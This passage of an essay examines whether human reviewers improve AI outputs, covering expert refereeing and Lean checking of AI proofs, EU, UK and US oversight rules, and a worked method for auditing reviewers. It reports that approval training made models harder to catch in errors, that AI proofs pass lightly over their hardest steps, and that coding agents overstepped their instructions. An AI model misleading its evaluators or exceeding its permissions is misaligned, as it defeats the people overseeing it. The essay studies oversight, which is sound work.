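In the override condition, the last column is 1 − *a*, the share of wrong answers that the reviewer fails to reverse. In the first row, training on approval lowered *a* from 0.59 to 0.35 without making the model noticeably more accurate, so a reviewer would have had about as many errors to find and been less likely to catch them.

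Wen and colleagues tested small models from 2023 and gave evaluators only three minutes to check a long passage. Even before RLHF, the evaluators did only slightly better than chance on the reading task. The study therefore shows that ordinary training can have this effect, but not how large the effect is in current models or with reviewers who have several hours.

In the debate experiment, by contrast, more persuasive models made judges more accurate. The most likely explanation for the difference is that a debater has an opponent who benefits from exposing its errors. But the debate judges also had verified quotations, and the evaluators in the other study were in a hurry, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having an opponent.

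### Expert referees and AI proofs

The evidence from mathematics is more encouraging. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI on research problems that people have solved but not published. In its October round, five AI systems each had 24 hours to solve ten problems without human input (First Proof, 2026). Thirty expert reviewers then met at Carnegie Mellon University for two days to grade the solutions.

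According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), the grading was double blind, and the referees scored correctness, exposition and the crediting of earlier work separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that two or three referees read each submission and rated it from −1 to 1. A solution counted as correct if its average correctness score was at least 0.5. By this standard, the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and the others solved four, three and none.

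Wrong solutions could receive negative scores, while blank submissions and results acknowledged as partial received zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the evaluation therefore includes the burden of reading a wrong proof. A system that could recognize its own failures would save the referees work. Anthropic's system, Siege, submitted nothing for five of the ten problems.

Separate scores also help stop referees from mistaking good writing for good mathematics, an error that approval training can exploit. ProofCouncil got nine problems right, yet a third of its solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

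An average score can hide disagreement between referees. A 0.5 could come from two scores of 0.5, or from a 1 and a 0. The project's June round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), offers a closer look at individual judgments. Referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The organizers told referees who were unsure whether an error was minor to ask themselves whether they would trust another expert to fix it without checking the result.

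Referees wrote nine reports on four solutions to the first problem, which was in computability theory. They all agreed about three of the solutions, asking for minor revisions to two because of missing citations and rejecting one, which tried to prove the opposite of the truth. They disagreed only about the fourth, which one referee called essentially flawless and another sent back for clearer wording, though both thought its mathematics was correct.

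The referees agreed closely, but on only one problem. They could also ask one another mathematical questions, although they had instructions to reach their own verdicts. Their agreement doesn't establish that they were right, because they could have missed the same error. If each referee independently had a 20% chance of missing an error, two would both miss it only 4% of the time, but both are likely to miss a subtle gap.

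The referees needed far less time than the people who had solved the problems. Those who wrote a June problem about random processes had worked on it for four to five weeks, and the referees graded all the round's solutions within days. One AI system solved that problem by a different method from theirs, and the referees recognized that it worked. Someone who could only compare an answer with a known solution might have marked it wrong.

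Checking a proof can still be hard. In the first round, early in 2026, the organizers found some AI solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, told Scientific American (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*) that AI proofs contain mistakes no person who understood the vocabulary would make. Fluent technical writing usually indicates that a human author is competent, so a referee who relies on it may look for errors in the wrong places. In June, the AI solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the most difficult ones.

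Referees are also scarce. In October OpenAI released 372 results on open problems at once. The October meeting graded at most 45 solutions in two days, and at that pace thirty suitable experts would need more than two weeks to referee each of OpenAI's results once. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14 others, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

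AI judges could share the work, but in early 2026 *QEDBench* found that leading models gave university-level proofs higher marks than human experts did. Lenient judges are least useful on proofs that are plausible but wrong, which is where referees most need help.

### A proof too long to read

Computers can check some proofs without a reviewer's judgment. Lean is a programming language in which an author writes a proof as steps that follow by fixed rules from axioms and earlier results. A program called a kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. About 42% of OpenAI's 372 results came with complete Lean proofs.

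On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A person who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days just to read it.

The Lean community certified the proof the next day. It used four criteria that, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier for AI-generated proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the proof met each one:

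1. **The statement is correct.** The definition of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same file.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
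4. **The proof is valid.** Several checking programs, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted it.

The fourth step depends on the checking programs being reliable. Two of them have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming the standard axioms of set theory. The programs also worked on an inert copy of the proof, so code hidden in the original could not interfere with them. The differently built programs also agreed, which is one of the grounds for trust that Durán and Formanek list.

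The work was also fast. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker took 28 minutes and another just over three minutes, both on large computers. The definition that people had to vet is two lines of code, although it relies on other definitions in Mathlib.

People therefore had to judge whether the statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but they could leave checking the 17 million lines to the computers. KIberblick pointed out that nobody yet understood the proof. Mathematicians still want to understand it, but they could know it was correct without doing so.

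Proof length limits computer checking much less than it limits human refereeing. *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra* (2026) describes 445 machine-checked proofs about small algebraic structures. A person could read the median proof, at 334 lines, but not the longest, at 333,557. The longest took more than a day to build on one processor core, but its result is as certain as the others.

### Easier to check than to produce

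People judge answers well when checking them is easier than producing them. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. They can do this however opaque the source is, and however much better it is at arithmetic. The highlighted paths in the maze experiment were also easy to check, because anyone could see when a path ran through a wall.

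Reviewers also need enough time to check the work. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the whole passage, and careful readers could find the right answer in it, but three minutes was not enough. First Proof used only problems with short known proofs and gave each solution to specialists in the field. A non-specialist reviewing the same proofs would have had little to judge them by except how convincing they sounded.

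A forecast is at the other extreme, because no calculation can confirm on the day it is made that the chance of a clash is 70% rather than 55%. But the analyst can check some of the definitions and evidence behind the figure. She can find out whether "clash" in the model's records includes warning shots, which the official may not have in mind. This is similar to how mathematicians vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. If the model cites a satellite image of troops at a crossing, she can check the image's date.

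Such checks require the model to show more than its answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves reviewers less to inspect. If the analyst receives only the 70%, she can compare it with the model's past record and her own knowledge, but she has no reasoning steps or sources to check.

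## What oversight rules ask of reviewers

Laws and official guidance increasingly require a person to review an AI system's output, even when the reviewer has little information beyond the output itself. The rules describe the abilities and powers a reviewer should have, but they rarely require anyone to check whether the review makes the final answers more accurate.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

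The European Union's AI Act has one of the most detailed lists of what a reviewer should be able to do. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many that employers, schools, lenders and police use. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected performance
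2. remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much (automation bias)
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
5. interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

An office can quickly give reviewers the power to override or stop a system. Understanding the system's limits and interpreting its output take skill, which reviewers may have no way to acquire when the model is opaque. The rules require only that reviewers be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and a reviewer who is aware of it can still accept a wrong suggestion.

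The article concerns what a system's design makes possible, so a system could arguably comply even if its reviewers seldom caught an error. Article 26 also requires organizations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 15's accuracy requirement applies to the system itself, not to the decisions people make after reviewing its output.

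*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how to check whether oversight works. A checklist is cheap but may show only that a stop button exists. An experiment that tests whether people can oversee the system effectively is more informative, but it costs more and its results may not apply in another workplace.

When a system identifies someone remotely, for example from their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The second check helps less than it might seem to, because the same resemblance can fool both people. EU or national lawmakers can waive it for police and border control if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

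These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, and Leaseurope, a trade body, gives August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so the border analyst's model would probably never fall under Article 14.

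### "Meaningful" involvement in data-protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as a refusal of credit. An organization can avoid the restriction by involving a person in the decision, so whether the restriction applies depends on what counts as involvement.

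Guidance that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018 requires human review to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

The EU's Court of Justice extended this reasoning in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating this probability was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even though the bank formally made the lending decision.

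The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the test into legislation by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also allows more solely automated decisions than before, provided that people can learn about them, comment on them, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

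These tests concern the reviewer's influence, not her accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right yes-or-no answer in 95% of cases, and a reviewer reverses 5% of its answers at random. She influences the results but lowers accuracy to 90.5%. A colleague who studies every case and correctly concludes that she can't improve on the model will accept every answer, so her review will look like a token gesture from the outside.

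Earlier guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator partly deals with this by warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The careful colleague could meet that standard by recording her reasons. But an organization that worries about its agreement rate might prefer reviewers who disagree more often, whether or not they are right.

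### Guidance for intelligence analysts

*ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates US intelligence agencies. It makes staff responsible for analysis and decisions that draw on AI and requires that they be able to review, challenge, reject or replace the AI's findings when appropriate. Agencies must also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it.

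The directive requires agencies to audit their AI periodically and test it for unexpected changes in performance. Its policy section does not require similar tests of the people who overrule the AI. An agency could comply by recording its model's accuracy in detail without learning whether analysts' changes make the outputs more accurate.

The rules may soon change. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) was developing a new policy framework and standards to speed up the use of AI.

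According to Federal News Network, a separate US standard signed in December 2024 covers how analysts cite public and commercial data, including AI-powered services. GovCIO Media's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* quotes an official who says analysts can cite a machine's scores and how they were determined. If the border analyst's model were a commercial service, she could cite its 70% beside her own 55%, preserving both for later comparison.

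In the UK, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets standards for analysts across government. PHIA (2025) requires assessments to be auditable, meaning that full references must support each judgment. Analysts express probability using terms from a "Probability Yardstick" instead of percentages. PHIA's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* says this is because most judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and a number could make them look too precise.

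That reason is weaker when the judgment starts from a model's probability. On the Yardstick, "likely" covers roughly 55% to 75%, so a reader would see the same word whether the analyst kept the model's 70% or cut it to 55%. The final report would not show her adjustment, and nobody could score it later unless she had kept the figures elsewhere.

### What analysts and officials report about trust

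The fullest UK evidence comes from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to invented AI outputs in an election security scenario.

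The officials scrutinized AI-based intelligence much more closely than is usual for other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with models they could not interpret, and they wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret. They were more confident that AI could detect events than that it could explain what had caused them. Most thought AI findings were a good reason to investigate further, but not to take high-stakes action without other support. Asking for corroboration makes sense only if the model has not already used the other source.

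Participants generally agreed that a final report usually needs to state only that AI played a part, because the analyst has already accounted for the model's limitations. Hughes and colleagues suggest she could do this by reducing the technical measures to two, the model's accuracy and its consistency in the past, and combining them into one confidence rating that helps her choose a Yardstick term. This makes the report easier for a busy minister to use, but it leaves the hardest part of the work to the analyst, and nobody tested whether analysts do it well.

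The researchers recognize part of the difficulty, noting that an analyst needs more expertise in the subject than the model has to judge whether its output is relevant, which "may not always be guaranteed". They also recommend combining human judgment with AI, and cite Meehl's book and the review by Grove and colleagues as evidence that statistical tools improve people's decisions. But those works mostly compared clinicians and formulas working separately, so they are better evidence for using a formula than for having someone review its results.

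The exercise took place in January 2024 and involved 16 people who knew that researchers were watching. Officials may trust AI more by now. How much people say they trust a model also may not match how they use its output. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory write that it remains unclear how analysts use the uncertainty figures that AI systems give them, and they are planning experiments on this.

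More recent essays in the CIA's journal focus more on loss of judgment than on distrust. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, points out that AI increasingly performs tasks that only people used to do, including generating hypotheses. Edmondson, in *Judgment Under tempo*, argues that systems built for speed can make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error. Both warnings are plausible, but neither essay measures the effect.

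### Green's objection

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that human oversight rules can do more harm than good. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that restrict solely automated decisions, protect human discretion or require meaningful human input. Green finds that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies describe, and that the policies therefore legitimize faulty or controversial algorithms by making them seem safe.

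A promise of human review can lead an agency to adopt a model it would otherwise reject, even if the review makes the model little safer. Suppose an agency would never let a model refuse benefits automatically, because it would wrongly refuse 10% of eligible claimants. The agency adopts the model because staff will review every refusal. If staff catch one wrongful refusal in 20, 9.5% of eligible claimants are still refused.

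In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing offenders, although its owner kept the method secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limitations and said that the score must not determine the sentence. The ruling relied on judges to give an opaque score the right weight.

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any proposed human review works. The public could then examine and approve the plan before the agency adopted it.

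The claim that people cannot perform the role is too strong, since a tenth of the bail judges in one city outperformed the algorithm. But a rule that applies to all reviewers can't rely on the skill of a tenth of them. Green's remedy also assumes that public bodies will judge the evidence better than reviewers judge the outputs, which is untested. Those bodies would at least have more time, and would look at a system's whole record instead of one case.

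### Review in large numbers

Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have many cases to get through on a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025). In an extreme example, ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by an algorithm over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account.

People review the actions of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, on an even larger scale. Many of these agents request the user's permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests.

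That figure doesn't show whether users were careless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and a user refuses 70. She might have refused all 10 harmful ones and 60 she disliked for other reasons. Or she might have refused requests at random, which would stop fewer than one harmful request on average. We can't tell which happened without a record of which requests were harmful.

Anthropic has since offered an automatic check in place of many of these requests. In Anthropic's tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped its instructions. Nobody can say whether the check is better or worse than users without knowing how many of those 52 actions users would have approved.

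Experienced users seem to oversee the agent differently. Another Anthropic analysis found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong, although many interruptions probably just add an instruction.

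Discrimination is one of the harms that oversight rules are meant to prevent. In an experiment published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair.

The professionals overrode the discriminatory system no more often than the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In this setting, choosing a fairer model would have helped more than having a person check an unfair one.

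### Purposes other than accuracy

Defenders of human review can answer that it has purposes other than accuracy. A reviewer can also be accountable for a decision, hear a challenge to it, apply values that the model lacks, or stop the system. An accuracy score doesn't measure these other purposes. But some of them depend on noticing errors, so human review may serve fewer of them if reviewers almost never do.

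The law can hold a person responsible, but not a model. However, blaming a reviewer who could not have detected an error neither compensates the victim nor prevents the next mistake. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a reviewer a "moral crumple zone" because she absorbs the blame for a system she barely controls, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Accountability works better if it rests with the manager who chose the model, set its cut-off and decided how many cases each reviewer would handle, even if that manager reviews no individual outputs.

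**Contestability.** Review can still serve this purpose well, because the person affected can point out the error. If a patient's risk score includes her pets' prescriptions, she can tell her doctor, who may not know that they were for the pets. Appeals also make review selective. Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions and 95% are right. If a fifth of the people it wrongs appeal, and 2% of the others do, the reviewer receives 100 wrong decisions and 190 right ones. The model's odds of being right fall from 19 to 1 among all decisions to 1.9 to 1 among the appeals, which makes the override condition far easier to meet.

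Appeals don't correct the other 400 wrong decisions, and people rarely appeal against errors in their favor. To appeal, people also need to know that a decision was made and roughly why, and nobody can appeal against the border model's 70%.

**Value judgments.** A judge might release a defendant despite a correctly calculated high risk score because he is the only person caring for a sick child. If he later misses court, her decision will count as a mistake in an accuracy score. Review for this purpose does not depend on detecting errors. But judges with different values will treat similar defendants differently, and the experiment on hiring and lending suggests that reviewers won't necessarily apply the values the law prefers. Where a value can be stated in advance, such as how much worse a missed clash is than a false alarm, settling it once for every case is fairer.

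The border analyst should generally leave such judgments to the official. If she raises an estimate from 70% to 90% because a missed clash would be terrible, he can't tell how much of the figure comes from evidence and how much from her caution, and he may then add caution of his own.

**The power to stop a system** is useful only if someone notices that something is wrong. A reviewer would notice if the model gave every border the same probability, but a gradual decline is much harder to see. Suppose a model's errors rise from 50 to 100 in every 1,000 outputs, and the reviewer catches 2% of them. She finds one error per 1,000 outputs before the decline and two after it, which is almost no evidence of a decline. Anyone who compared the outputs with what later happened would see the errors double. The power to stop the system is therefore still useful, but more so to the person who keeps records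 of outputs and outcomes than to the reviewer.

### How to audit reviewers

An organization that requires review to improve accuracy can test whether it does. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from the UK's defense laboratory, Dstl, warns that such testing is difficult. Dstl's researchers found experiments on analysts less helpful than they had hoped, partly because few analysts were available and partly because nobody knows what would have happened if a decision had been different.

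Probability forecasts avoid much of the second problem. If the office saves the model's figure, it knows exactly what it would have sent without review. An audit then has four parts:

1. **Log the model's output before review.** The reviewer also writes down her own estimate before she sees the model's, at least for a random sample of cases.
2. **Score both versions.** When the outcome is known, the office calculates the Brier score of the model's original figure and of the figure that the reviewer sent.
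3. **Compare them with a fixed average.** The office combines the model's figure with the reviewer's first estimate, using weights that it chose beforehand.
4. **Plant known errors.** The office occasionally shows the reviewer a wrong output, and makes sure that it goes no further. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Suppose an office audits 400 warnings, each of which the model gave a 70% probability. Clashes followed 280 of them, so the model was well calibrated. The analysts left 240 warnings unchanged, lowered 100 to 60% and lowered 60 to 40%. Their own first estimates for these groups were 80%, 50% and 30%, respectively. The fixed average gives the analyst and the model equal weight, and the scores use the 0-to-1 scale.

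| What analysts sent | Warnings | Clashes | Model alone | After review | Fixed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (unchanged) | 240 | 180 | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.188 |
| 60% | 100 | 70 | 0.210 | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| 40% | 60 | 30 | 0.290 | 0.260 | 0.250 |
| All warnings | 400 | 280 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.205 |

Review barely improved the score, and the fixed average did slightly better than review. The small trims worsened the score because clashes followed 70% of those warnings, as the model had forecast. The large cuts helped, although 50% would have been better than 40%. If the office had allowed only the large cuts, the score would have been almost as good as the fixed average's.

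The analysts clearly had some ability to spot false alarms. Half of the warnings they cut to 40% were false alarms, compared with 30% of all warnings. Someone who chose 60 warnings at random would find that many false alarms less than once in 500 attempts.

The evidence that the cuts improved accuracy is much weaker. Each cut lowered the Brier score by 0.33 if no clash followed and raised it by 0.27 if one did. With 27 false alarms instead of 30, the gain would have disappeared. To be reasonably sure of a gain this size, the office would need nearly 400 large cuts instead of 60. It would probably have to pool several analysts' records, which could hide an unusually good analyst.

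Planting errors gives a quicker answer to a narrower question. Suppose the office also shows the analysts 20 warnings with a figure copied from the wrong border, and they reject or sharply cut 6. They have detected 30% of the planted errors, twice the 15% of ordinary warnings that they cut sharply. With only 20 tests, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The test also covers only the kind of fault that the office thought to plant. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, they may make reviewers more watchful than usual.

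Warnings can distort the scores by changing what the official does. If the analyst raises a figure to 90%, the official may send mediators who prevent the clash, and her change will look like a mistake. If she lowers a figure, he may do nothing, and a clash he could have prevented will count against her too. The office should therefore record how he responded and check whether the results hold for warnings that led to no action.
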